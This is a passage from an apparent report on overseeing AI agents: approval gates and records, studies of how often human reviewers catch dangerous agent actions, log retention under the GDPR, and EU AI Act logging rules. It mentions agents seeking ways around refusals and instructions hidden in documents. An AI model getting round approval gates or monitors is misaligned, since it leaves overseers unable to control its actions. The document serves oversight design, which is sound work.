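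The written instruction is still worth keeping because an agent that expects the gate can have the information ready for the manager and is less likely to waste time looking for a way around a refusal.

### A model approval record

The following record would let an investigator check each step of the gate. It uses the example in which the account number changes after approval.

| Field | Invoice example |
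|---|---|
| Format version and serial number | Version 1, approval 907 |
| Trace and span identifiers | Those of the invoice run and its approval request |
| Agent, and person who set the task | Payments agent with its version, accounts clerk |
| Rule that required approval, with version | "Payments over 10,000 euros", version 7 |
| Exact action | Order 3381: pay 48,000.00 EUR to the supplier's account ending in 2093 |
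| Hash of the action, and method | 5d0a, SHA-256 over a fixed format |
| Sources of the main details | Amount from the attachment, account number from the supplier database |
| What the approver saw | Stored copy of the screen, including warnings |
| Request time and deadline | 09:14:17, end of the next working day |
| Approver and limit of authority | Finance manager, up to 100,000 euros |
| How the approver proved their identity | Company login with a security key |
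| Decision, time and any comment | Approved, 09:47:22 |
| Second approver | Not required |
| Expiry and permitted uses | 09:52:22, one use |
| Final check | Order received had hash c83e, no match |
| Outcome | Payment stopped, no bank reference |
| Signatures | Approval system for the decision, payment tool for the check and outcome |

The gate should also keep a record of refused and expired requests. Each stored record should include the full account number, since more than one account could have the same last four digits.

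The entry on how the approver proved their identity matters because someone else may have signed for them. In AP2, the company that provides the agent can sign a mandate in place of the buyer if the other parties trust that company. A valid signature then shows that the provider vouches for the buyer's consent, which is weaker evidence than a signature made with the buyer's own key.

Two systems have to write the record, because the approval system can record what the manager saw and decided, but only the payment tool can record which order it finally received. AP2 handles this with signed receipts, each containing a hash of the mandate it corresponds to. The payment tool could do the same by putting the approval's serial number and hash in its own log entry, so that an auditor can start from either system and find the matching record in the other.

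## Whether human approval catches bad actions

An approval record can show that the finance manager approved the 48,000-euro payment, but not that the manager checked it first. Someone who approves every request without reading it leaves the same signatures as a careful reviewer. Most of the data on how people handle approval requests comes from coding agents, because software developers were the first to use agents on a large scale.

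### How often people say yes

Users of Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier company post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%.

These rates don't prove that users are careless. If 97% of commands are safe, a perfect reviewer will approve 97%. Users also reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so they are willing to say no. But they may reject a plan because they prefer a different design, and a routine command leaves little to disagree with.

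The approval rate also leaves out actions that never triggered an approval prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for those with 750. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

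Anthropic interprets this as experienced users switching from approving each step to monitoring the work. That may be true, but the most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and the next was that the agent was slow or excessive (17%). Neither reason shows that these users would notice a dangerous command. Monitoring also suits code better than payments, since a developer can often undo a bad edit.

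Developers who carefully review a coding agent's code may still approve its actions without close review. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. The difference was not statistically significant. Knowing about the risks didn't seem to help either. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who didn't. These are self-reports from volunteers, so the exact percentages may not hold for developers in general.

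### What people miss in experiments

Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, but did not run it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

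The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real developer would, and Anthropic published the result to justify a change to its product. Even so, 13.6% is very low for commands that were meant to be obvious. Companies can also have software approve routine actions automatically. This may catch more dangerous actions than a tired reviewer does, but it still misses some.

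People did better in a shorter test with everyday tasks. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked people without a software background to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. The 34 participants who had to approve or block each action blocked 59.6% of those seven actions on average. Some of the approvals probably reflected what people wanted, since 88% approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight but only 21% approved a public post about the trip.

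Hidden errors are harder to catch. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks each to complete with a coding agent. In two of each person's tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that passed the checks provided. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 defects with a recorded outcome. In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence that the code was right at 4 or 5 out of 5.

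In all but six of the 71 cases, the participant did something beyond the compulsory check, but it was often too general to help, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. One defect made a billing program ignore refunds. Testing a charge with an equal refund would have exposed it, but testing a cancelled charge would not. Similarly, a finance manager could confirm the invoice's amount and the supplier's name without checking the account number.

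Knowledge of the subject mattered more than experience with agents. Beginners in the programming language fixed 17% of the defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, while familiarity with AI agents made no measurable difference. The groups were small, but the result suggests that a company should choose approvers for their knowledge of payments.

### Alert fatigue, automation bias and Green's critique

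Doctors faced a similar problem long before AI agents. Prescribing software warns them about allergies and dangerous drug combinations. In a 2006 review, *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of such alerts. Many of the alerts didn't matter for the patient, so overriding them was often correct. Alert fatigue sets in when frequent irrelevant warnings lead people to dismiss an important one.

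Automation bias is undue trust in a machine's suggestion. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which found that people working with imperfect decision aids miss problems the aid fails to flag and follow its incorrect advice. Experts do this too, and training and instructions haven't prevented it. People reviewing an approval request are prone to the same bias, because the agent has in effect already recommended the action.

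Reviewers may also lose the skill they need. Gan and Gan describe a study of colonoscopies in which doctors began using AI to help find adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. The detection rate in procedures without the AI then fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so changes in the patients or the doctors' effort could explain some of the fall.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies and argued that people generally can't perform the oversight these policies expect. The policies can then do harm by making a flawed algorithm look safe enough to adopt and by letting agencies and vendors shift the blame to the person who signed off. Green wanted agencies, before deploying an algorithm, to justify using one at all and to show evidence that the proposed form of oversight works.

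Green focused mainly on algorithms that inform decisions about people, such as predictions of whether a defendant will reoffend. Reviewers have no known answer to check such a prediction against, whereas a finance manager can check a supplier's account number before approving a payment. Approval gates could therefore work better for payments than oversight has worked for predictions. Green's demand for evidence still applies, though, and the experiments with coding agents are a good reason to test a gate rather than assume it works.

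### The arithmetic of attention

Suppose a company's agents take 2,000 actions a day and a proper check of each takes three minutes. Checking every action would take 100 hours a day, more than twelve people could do in eight-hour shifts without breaks. Checking 5% would take 5 hours, which one person could manage.

Superficial review takes much less time. Yan's participants who approved every action spent about eight seconds on each. At that speed, one person could click through all 2,000 in under four and a half hours, and the company could truthfully say that a human had approved every action. Even three minutes may be too short for difficult cases. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes where they didn't, though these times included getting the agent to write the code.

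A reviewer can only catch a bad action if the gate selects it and the reviewer notices what is wrong:

share of bad actions caught = share selected × share of those noticed

Suppose that 20 of the 2,000 actions are bad. The table compares a reviewer who notices 13.6% of the bad actions they see, as Anthropic's testers did, with one who notices half. The targeted gate sends 100 actions for review, of which 16 are bad, a number invented for this example.

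| Gate | Review time at 3 minutes each | Bad actions selected | Caught if reviewer notices 13.6% | Caught if reviewer notices 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | 100 hours | 20 | 2.7 (14%) | 10 (50%) |
| Random 5% | 5 hours | 1 on average | 0.1 (0.7%) | 0.5 (2.5%) |
| Targeted 5% | 5 hours | 16 | 2.2 (11%) | 8 (40%) |

Even a perfect reviewer of the random sample would catch only 5% of the bad actions on average. The better reviewer at the targeted gate catches three times as many bad actions as the worse reviewer checking everything, in a twentieth of the time. Sending more actions for review raises the share of bad actions selected, but it also tires the reviewers, so they may notice less.

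Some organisations already rely almost entirely on automated filters to select what people review. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic's AI monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agents' work a week, and that people read about 50 of them after automated filtering. These people review actions after the event rather than approve them beforehand, but even skilled reviewers can't catch a bad action if the filter discards the transcript that shows it.

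### Fewer and better-chosen gates

Because approvals take time, it is better to have a few well-chosen gates, and some companies could probably manage with very few. When Anthropic had Claude classify nearly a million tool calls by its customers' agents, only 0.8% appeared irreversible. If that share held for the company with 2,000 actions a day, 16 would need approval, which would take 48 minutes. The share could be much higher for agents that mostly send e-mails or make payments. A gate for irreversible actions alone would also miss an agent that reads confidential files.

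There is less evidence that people review more carefully when they get fewer prompts. For another 44 of Yan's participants, software let eight harmless actions through and asked about the other ten, including all seven that went beyond the task. These participants spent about 12 seconds on each prompt, compared with eight for the people who got all 18, but blocked a slightly smaller share of the bad actions (53.9%). Filtering the prompts therefore saved effort but didn't improve detection. Eighteen prompts may be too few to cause fatigue, though, and a more relevant test for a busy company would compare hundreds of prompts a day with a handful.

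Leaving the choice to users worked worse. A third group of 35 set their own rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They mostly chose "ask me", then approved two-thirds of the bad actions they were asked about. Overall, the group blocked only about 40% of bad actions. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) points out that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference, so a company also shouldn't treat a long run of approvals as a reason to stop asking.

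### Requests that show evidence

Many approval prompts don't give users enough information to make a good decision. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 31 of them, a prompt had shown the user a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. In 80 reports, the user had let actions run without prompts. Because the reports only cover problems, they don't show how often users approve uninformative requests safely.

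Showing people what an action will change may help them catch bad ones. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who inspected line-by-line comparisons of code changes were less likely to approve four of the seven types of action without close review. This correlation may arise because careful people do both.

More evidence on the screen can also give false reassurance. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) had 12 employees of a technology firm judge whether an agent had answered questions correctly. Each person used both a standard display of the agent's steps and a new one that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence. Accuracy was 73% with the standard display and 77% with the new one, a negligible difference in such a small study. Participants correctly rejected wrong answers faster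 with the new display, but they were also more confident when they accepted wrong answers, averaging 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6 with the standard display.

The new display put a green check mark beside each requirement the agent assessed as met, even when the agent was wrong, which may explain some of the misplaced confidence. The risk of false check marks is another reason to have ordinary software build the approval screen instead of the agent.

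### Planted test cases and rotation

To measure how often its reviewers catch bad requests, a company can plant fake ones that the system will never carry out. Airports do this by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. Anthropic's study shows the method also works for approval prompts. The fakes have to resemble plausible mistakes, because obvious ones make reviewers look better than they are. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) used plausible errors in AI-written plans, such as a missing essential step.

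A small number of tests gives only a rough estimate. If a manager catches 10 of 20 fakes, the manager's true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 70%. A company could pool the results of several reviewers to better estimate how well the gate works as a whole.

It is less clear that planted tests make people more careful. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants the results of their first three tasks before giving them three more. The share of hidden defects fixed rose from 28% to 51%, though practice could account for some of the gain. Participants also fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The 1-of-11 figure comes from only six people. If the effect is real, an occasional test won't keep reviewers alert for long.

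No one seems to have directly tested rotating the people who approve agents' actions, either within a day or over months. The decline during Anthropic's sessions suggests that shorter shifts might help, although testers who had seen 50 prompts may have differed in other ways from those who saw the dangerous command early.

Over longer periods, companies could have approvers regularly do the underlying work themselves to keep their skills. Gan and Gan point to American nuclear reactor operators, who must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts a quarter to keep an active licence. Their licence rule is a precedent for requiring practice, but it isn't evidence that the same rule would improve approvals. Rotating approvers also has a drawback, since a new approver may not recognise that a regular supplier's invoice looks odd.

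### Refusal rates and decision times

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends judging human oversight by measures such as detection, intervention quality and time taken, rather than by whether an approval button exists. Refusal rates and decision times are the easiest measures to collect, but both are easy to misread.

A gate's refusal rate does not measure how well its reviewers catch bad actions. If two managers each refuse 3 of 100 requests, one may have stopped three frauds while the other delayed three honest suppliers. A refusal rate near zero is a reason to investigate, particularly if the gate is supposed to select risky actions for review, but no single rate is right for every gate.

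Companies should report wrongful refusals alongside catch rates, because a manager who refuses everything will pass every planted test. In a numerical illustration by Gan and Gan, a reviewer who has lost skill catches 21.5% of errors and wrongly rejects 5% of good work. The same reviewer could catch 50.6% of errors by becoming more suspicious, but would then wrongly reject 20% of good work. That might be a good trade for large payments and a terrible one for routine e-mails.

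Short decision times are more informative than long ones. Nobody can compare two account numbers and read a warning in one second, so a run of one-second approvals is strong evidence of rubber-stamping. The 33 minutes in the invoice trace, however, could include half an hour when the manager was at lunch. Longer work was associated with better detection in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, but a manager who knows that the company measures time can wait before clicking, so rewarding slow decisions would make the measure less reliable.

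### What the log has to show

An outsider needs to check both what the gate selected and what the reviewer noticed. The approval record from the previous section covers a single decision, so the log has to add the following:

| What to record | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|
| All actions, including those that skipped the gate, with the rule or standing permission that let them through | Whether bad actions avoided review |
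| When the request appeared on the reviewer's screen, as well as when the system sent it | Whether the reviewer had time to read it |
| Which evidence the reviewer opened | Whether they looked at the details that mattered |
| The reviewer's other decisions that day, with times | Whether approvals came in bursts or quality fell with fatigue |
| The reasons for each refusal, and what the agent did next | Whether refusals were justified and had any effect |
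| Planted tests and the reviewer's responses | How many bad requests the reviewer noticed |
| Approved actions that later turned out to be bad | What the reviewer missed in real work |

Few companies are likely to have all this yet. Only 20% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey logged or audited their agents' actions.

The company shouldn't be able to leave out the tests its reviewers failed. It could send the auditor a hash of the full list of planted tests beforehand and reveal the list afterwards. The reviewer's screen must not show which requests are tests, and the log should label them only after the reviewer decides.

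The auditor can check the gate's selection by examining a random sample of the actions that skipped review. This works well for common problems but poorly for rare ones. If 300 sampled actions are all fine, the auditor can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the unreviewed actions are bad. But 1,900 unreviewed actions a day could still include up to 19 bad ones, so the auditor should also check large payments and changed bank details.

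A log with these fields can show rubber-stamping more easily than real review. Forty payments approved two seconds apart would show that the reviewer wasn't checking them, but a reviewer who spent three minutes on a decision with the right document open might still have given it no thought. The best evidence of real review is a record of catching realistic planted errors without refusing many good requests.

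## Retention, privacy, access and cost

Data that shows a manager is rubber-stamping approvals also shows how that manager spends the day. An agent's prompts can be even more sensitive because they contain whatever the agent read. Mondaq's *It Reads Your Email, Files Your Claims, And Never Asks Permission* (2026) gives examples such as e-mails, personnel files, medical charts and credentials that a coding agent finds in source code.

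An investigator would prefer to keep the whole log for years, since nobody knows in advance which document will matter. But data-protection law pushes companies to collect less and delete it sooner. A company can reduce this conflict, though not remove it, by treating parts of the log differently.

### What data-protection law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to log entries about identifiable people, and the UK has a very similar law. In the invoice run, these people include the clerk, the finance manager and whoever signed the supplier's e-mail. The most relevant rules are:

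- Purpose limitation: a company may not collect data for one purpose and then use it for an incompatible one. If it records decision times to test the approval gate, it can't quietly use them to set the manager's bonus.
- Minimisation: the company may collect only what the purpose requires. The log needs the account number, but not the rest of the mailbox that the agent searched.
- Storage limitation: the company may keep the data only as long as the purpose requires. The GDPR gives no number of months, so the company has to justify its own.
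- Access and deletion: people can ask for a copy of their data and, in some circumstances, have it deleted.

The right to deletion has exceptions for data that the company must keep by law or needs for a legal claim. A fraudster therefore can't have the evidence deleted once a dispute has begun. The company has weaker grounds for keeping everyone else's data in case a dispute arises later. The AI Act's six-month minimum for some systems' logs is a reason to keep those logs, but not every prompt.

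*AI compliance* (Diana, Craparo and colleagues, 2026), a law-firm podcast about regulated industries, describes organisations that store AI output for longer because they don't know what regulators will want. That uncertainty is a poor justification under the GDPR. Craparo offers a more useful test. Output that is evidence of a compliance process may be a record the firm must keep, while a draft that someone edits and saves elsewhere may not be. An approval record would usually fall into the first group.

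### Regulators' guidance on agents

Spain's data-protection authority, the AEPD, says in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026) that logs let an organisation trace and audit what an agent did, but become "hyper-surveillance" when they record more about users than privacy and security require. The AEPD suggests recording only what is essential for traceability and security, replacing names with codes, and setting expiry dates.

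It also warns that when a model serves several departments and its software logs every prompt, information about many unrelated people collects in one place, possibly at an outside company. The AEPD therefore recommends that the shared software log only the origin and type of each request. The organisation can keep the content in a separate log for each purpose. In the invoice case, the accounts department would hold the prompts, and the model's provider would hold only their origin and type.

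This is good for privacy but removes a second copy, like the one Dai and colleagues used to check their own recordings. A provider could preserve some of that benefit by keeping a hash of each call.

Other regulators are at an earlier stage. In October, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) opened a call for evidence on agents. According to Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026), the ICO suggested registering each agent to an owner, with a set purpose and permissions. The ICO also questioned whether one explanation before a workflow starts is enough when the agent's data sources can change with every run. In an ICO blog post, *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers*, Malcolm (2026) promises guidance in spring 2027. Ireland's Data Protection Commission disclosed on 4 December that it was discussing agents with global technology companies (*DPC statement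 on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools*, 2026).

### Storing a hash in place of the content

A company can log an attachment's hash instead of its text. If the supplier later produces the e-mail, an investigator can hash the attachment and confirm that the agent read exactly this file. But if nobody kept the file, the investigator can't recover its contents from the hash, and so can't find an instruction hidden in white text. Hashes therefore suit documents that another system reliably keeps, such as signed contracts, but not web pages, which may change the next day.

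A plain hash also gives little protection to short pieces of data. An account number with ten unknown digits has ten billion possible values, and one graphics card can hash them all in seconds. To prevent this kind of guessing, the company can mix a secret value into each hash. An investigator can still search for other payments to the same account if the company uses the same secret throughout the log. Using a new secret for each entry makes both guessing and searching harder.

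### Redaction at capture

Software can also remove sensitive details before it writes the entry. It should clearly do this for passwords, because an investigator needs to know which credential the agent used, not the password itself, and a log containing working passwords would help an attacker break into other systems.

Redacting other data can permanently destroy evidence. A filter that hides all account numbers would also hide the switch from the account ending in 2093 to the one ending in 4410. It would be better to replace each number with a consistent code, such as "account A" or "account B", and keep the key under stricter control. The log would still show that the manager approved payment to account A and the agent paid account B.

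Filters also miss some personal details. A simple pattern can match a card number, which has a fixed format, but not "the woman in accounts who is having chemotherapy". A company that relies on redaction should assume that some medical details will get through.

Replacing names with codes doesn't take the log outside the GDPR either. Mondaq's *Privacy Corner* explains draft guidelines from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection regulators. Under the draft, coded data can be anonymous for an independent recipient who can't realistically identify anyone. But if a vendor stores the log on the company's instructions and the company can identify the people in it, the data is personal for the vendor too.

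### Destroying a key to delete the data

Deleting one person's data from a log is difficult when copies exist in backups and on write-once storage. The company can encrypt each person's data with a separate key and destroy that key when it has to delete the data. Every copy then becomes unreadable. The hash chain still passes its check if it covers the encrypted text.

A company that already gives each event its own encryption key, as the Agent Flight Recorder does, could encrypt that key with a second key assigned to the person the event concerns.

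Deleting a person's data by destroying their encryption key works best for fields about one person. An e-mail may be from a customer, to a clerk, about a colleague, and software can't neatly divide the text among three keys. If the company destroys the customer's key, it may lose evidence about the clerk. It must also destroy any backups of the key. If the encryption method turns out to be weak, someone with an old copy of the log could still read the deleted data.

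Once a company destroys the key, investigators cannot recover the text, although the time of the action and the name of the tool may survive. Companies therefore need a way to suspend deletion as soon as they suspect an incident, but this doesn't help if they have already destroyed the key.

A dispute over a baptismal register raises a similar question about permanent records. A man asked the Diocese of Ghent to erase his details from the register, and the diocese crossed them out but left them readable. Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) reports that an adviser to the EU's top court took the view in October that the GDPR covers such registers. Under that opinion, if the national court requires erasure, the church would have to obscure the identifying details but could keep the date and place if they no longer identified him.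 The opinion isn't binding, but it suggests that a log's permanence would be a weak reason to refuse a deletion request.

### Different expiry dates

Metadata, such as times, tool names and rule numbers, usually reveals less than prompts, so a company can keep it longer. Published retention periods for whole logs are often around six months. Microsoft's *Enable Diagnostic Logging for AI Services and Agents* recommends keeping AI logs, including prompts, available for analysis for 90 to 180 days. *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (2026), from the White House's Office of Management and Budget, requires federal agencies to keep security logs searchable for six months and retrievable for a year.

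Six months is probably enough if the real supplier complains about an unpaid invoice. But if an auditor finds a January payment in March of the following year, the prompts will have gone. The auditor could still see who approved the payment and which account received it, but not why the agent used that account. It therefore makes sense to set periods by the consequences of the action as well as the type of data. For the payments agent, a reasonable starting point might be:

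| Data | Form in the log | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Passwords and keys | Name of the credential only | Same as the action's metadata |
| Time, tool, agent version, rule and verdict | Plain text | Three years |
| Payment order and approval record | Encrypted, with names as codes | As long as the company's accounts |
| Prompts and documents behind a payment | Encrypted | 18 months |
| Prompts for routine searches | Encrypted | One month |
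| Managers' decision times | Names as codes | Until the next test of the gate |

Metadata still needs an expiry date, because three years of time stamps can show when an employee started work, took breaks and fell behind.

### Who needs access

Few people need the whole log. The following table shows what each party might need after the invoice fraud:

| Party | What they need | Sensible limit |
|---|---|---|
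| Deployer's investigators | Full content of the affected runs | Temporary access, with a recorded reason |
| Provider of the agent or model | Exact prompt, settings and version, to find a fault | No use for training |
| Auditor | Approval records, a sample of actions and the hashes to check them | Codes instead of names where possible |
| Regulator | The records its legal powers cover | Secure transfer, with a list of what the company supplied |
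| Injured party | Records of the action that harmed them | Other people's data removed |

The injured party may have the hardest time getting access to the log. If the supplier never received its 48,000 euros, it can't use the GDPR to get the log, because the GDPR gives the right of access only to individuals. A person could ask for their own data but would not necessarily get the rules the agent followed or another customer's records. Either may need a contract or a court order to see more.

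Rules can also require companies and agencies to give authorities access to logs. OMB requires agencies to give logs to the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) on request after a known or suspected break-in, as far as the law allows. A company that rents its agent can hand over logs only if it can get them from the vendor. CISA wants technology providers to supply customers with high-quality audit logs at no extra charge.

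### Central logs as targets

A central log makes investigations easier, but it also makes data theft easier. The mail server, personnel system and accounts database may each have their own permissions, but if one log copies text from all three, anyone who breaks into that log can read all the copied text.

An attacker may also want to alter the log or switch it off. CISA warned about this in its Logging Reference Architecture, an August 2026 guide for federal agencies. According to Help Net Security's *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government*, the agency treats logging as a critical security function whose compromise can "blind detection" and "corrupt evidence". It prefers several well-governed separate stores to a central one that delays data, loses context or creates a fragile chokepoint.

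A good compromise for agents would be to keep metadata in the central log and leave prompts and documents in each department's own store. An investigator would then need several permissions, and a department might delete its part too early. OMB's highest maturity level safeguards logs by giving staff access only when they need it and requiring two approvals to retire old logs.

### Storage for 2,000 actions a day

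The company from the previous section, with 2,000 agent actions a day, would produce 366,000 in six months. Suppose each action leaves a trace like the invoice run's, with 12 spans, six of them model calls. At about 1.5 KB per span, a trace without content takes up roughly 20 KB. With content, each model call might include 40,000 tokens, or 160 KB of text, which brings the trace to about 1 MB. The smallest option is a single 512-byte entry per action, the size Bindschaedler and colleagues measured for the Agent Flight Recorder.

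Prices vary, so the table uses assumed rates of $5 per GB to load data into a searchable security platform and keep it there for six months, and 2.5 cents per GB per month for ordinary cloud storage. These rates roughly match large cloud companies' list prices in recent years.

| What the company keeps | Six months of data | Searchable platform, total | Ordinary storage, per month once full |
|---|---|---|---|
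| One audit entry per action | 0.19 GB | $1 | Under 1 cent |
| Traces without content | 7.3 GB | $37 | 18 cents |
| Traces with full content | 366 GB | $1,830 | $9 |

Even the most expensive option, six months of complete, searchable traces, costs only about as much as nine days of human review, assuming a reviewer works five hours a day at $40 an hour. A company of this size can't plausibly blame storage prices for missing records, though building the system and answering access requests would cost more than the storage.

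Costs matter at larger scales. With two million actions a day, keeping full content on the searchable platform would cost $1.83 million. Keeping only the traces there, without content, would cost about $37,000, and holding the full content in ordinary storage would add about $9,000 a month. For agents that work from screenshots, fifty 500 KB images per action would take up 25 MB, 25 times as much space as the text.

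OMB replaced a 2021 order on logging federal computer networks partly because keeping vast quantities of logs without a clear use had proved "neither operationally feasible nor cost-effective" for most agencies. In its guide, CISA likewise calls keeping everything in expensive storage "often unnecessary and unsustainable" (quoted in Federal News Network's *CISA wants agencies to maximize ‘insight’ from cyber data logging*, 2026). The new rules bind only the federal government, but Mondaq's *OMB Overhauls Federal Cyber Logging Requirements, Providing Clarity For Private Sector* expects them to become a benchmark for private companies.

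### Why collected logs are often unusable

A company can pay for all this storage and still have logs that are inadequate for an investigation. According to Help Net Security's summary of CISA's guide, this is usually because the data arrives too late, lacks key details, has unreliable timestamps or is kept only as a summary.

Late data is a particular problem with agents because they act fast. The invoice payment took two seconds. If its log entry arrives an hour later, nobody can use it to stop the next payment, and someone who searches the log before then may conclude that no payment took place.

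Small clock errors can reverse the order of events in a log. In the invoice trace, the payment began five seconds after the approval. If the payment tool's clock is six seconds slow, the log shows the payment starting before the approval, and a compliant run looks like a breach. OMB requires agencies to synchronise their clocks to a traceable source. A company can also include the approval's hash in the payment entry, which shows that the approval record already existed when the tool wrote that entry, even if the clocks were wrong.

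Summaries save space but drop details that seemed unimportant when they were written. For example, the summary "Agent obtained approval and paid supplier" is accurate but omits the account number. CISA treats AI-written summaries as derived data and wants agencies to preserve the link to the original record.

Barmettler (2026), in *CISA's Logging Reference Architecture Is Here and the Clock Just Started*, a blog post from a federal contractor, adds another cause: the software that interprets log entries can gradually stop matching their format. OpenTelemetry's changing attribute names could easily cause this. Barmettler also reports that CISA's guide asks agencies to log prompts, outputs and agents' decisions and actions, and to apply redaction through one controlled point. That makes redaction easier to check, but the unredacted text has to reach that point first, so it needs strong protection.

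OMB's maturity model measures coverage as the share of an agency's equipment with usable logs, from 50% at the first level to 95% at the highest. An agent platform could count as covered even if its payment records omitted the amounts. A better test would be to pick a five-month-old payment at random and ask someone who didn't build the system to find out who approved it, what the approver saw and where the account number came from.

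## European law and the logging standards written to meet it

A company whose payments agent failed that test would probably not breach the EU's AI Act. The Act requires logs and human oversight only for AI systems it classes as high-risk, and those duties start in December 2027 at the earliest. Standards bodies are still writing two technical standards on how to meet the logging duty.

### What the AI Act requires

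According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, high-risk systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" over their lifetime. The logs have to make the system traceable to a degree that suits its purpose, and they must cover events relevant to:

- identifying situations in which the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, or in which someone has substantially modified it
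- the provider's monitoring of the system after it goes on the market
- the deployer's monitoring of the system in use

Article 12 doesn't list the events to log, so a provider has to work out which prompts, tool calls or approvals serve these purposes. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as cameras that compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. Article 12(3), as quoted by the German data-protection consultancy DATUREX, requires these systems to record at least the start and end of each use, the database they searched, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

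The log must identify the people who check a match because, under Article 14, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration and border control. This is the closest the Act comes to an approval gate with its own record, but the minimum log fields don't include what the two people saw or when they decided.

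Article 14 requires other high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, but this is a weak safeguard because training hasn't prevented that bias in experiments. The form of oversight depends on the system's risks, autonomy and context, so the Act doesn't generally require anyone to approve an action beforehand. In IOSCO's terms, a person "on the loop" could be enough. Under Article 26, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

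Providers (under Article 19) and deployers (under Article 26) must keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose calls for it, unless other law, particularly data-protection law, provides otherwise. Neither article requires them to use shared identifiers, which an investigator would need to join their logs.

### Which agents count as high-risk

The Act has no category for agents. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as some medical devices, or is itself such a product. It is also high-risk if its intended purpose is listed in Annex III. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, that list covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes.

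The Act classifies systems by what they decide about people, and their autonomy matters little. Paying suppliers isn't on its list of high-risk uses, so the payments agent isn't high-risk, whatever the size of the invoice. Most agents that write software, answer e-mail or update customer records aren't high-risk either. An agent that screens job applications normally is, even if it does much less on its own.

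The Commission published draft guidelines on this classification on 19 May 2026, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*. Under the draft, the hiring agent would still be high-risk if a manager approved every rejection, because human involvement doesn't change the system's purpose. Splitting the work between agents wouldn't avoid the classification either, because an agent that summarises CVs and another that scores them would count as a single system.

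A system in a listed area is exempt from the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The exemption does not cover systems that profile people. A provider that relies on the exemption must document why its system qualifies before selling the system.

General-purpose office agents are harder to classify because their purpose depends on what the customer asks for. Under Article 25, a customer who gives such an agent a high-risk purpose takes on the provider's duties, including ensuring that the system can keep logs. A small firm that tells its office agent to rank job applicants may not realize that it has taken on these duties.

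The employment category also includes systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance. If a company used AI to evaluate its finance managers from the approval log, that tool could be high-risk even though the agent whose payments they approve is not.

### New dates and missing standards

The logging and oversight rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III, and a year later for AI built into regulated products. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The law firm Cooley notes that the regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of the original dates.

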